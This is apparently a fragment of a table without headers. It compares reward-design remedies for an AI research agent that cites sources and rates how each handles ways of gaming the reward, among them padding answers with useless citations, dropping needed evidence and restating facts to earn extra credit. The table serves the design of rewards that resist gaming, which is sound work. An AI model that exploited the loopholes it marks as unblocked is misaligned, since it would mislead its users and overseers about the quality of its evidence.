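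| Cap per claim | Limits it | No effect | Gives the agent a larger allowance | Allowed up to the cap |
| Price per citation | Discourages citations whose chance of helping is below the price | Still rewards deletion | Still rewards it | Small charge |
| Reward for marginal value | Duplicates earn nothing and lower the first source's reward | Discourages dropping evidence the answer needs | Little gain, since pieces share the same value | Discouraged |
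| Credit only at first appearance | No gain, but no penalty | Discourages missing listed facts | No gain | No gain, but no penalty |
| One citation per group of equivalent facts | Blocks duplicates, not irrelevant citations | No effect | No gain from restating a fact | Hidden from the text but kept on record |
| Coverage term | No effect without a precision term | Discourages it for listed points | No gain in coverage | No effect |
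| Reward only for correct answers with linked evidence | Useless pages cost nothing, up to a cap | Discourages skipping the question's own statements | No gain, since the statements are fixed | No effect |
| Test of whether the agent used its sources | Catches results cited without reading, but not one useless citation among several | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
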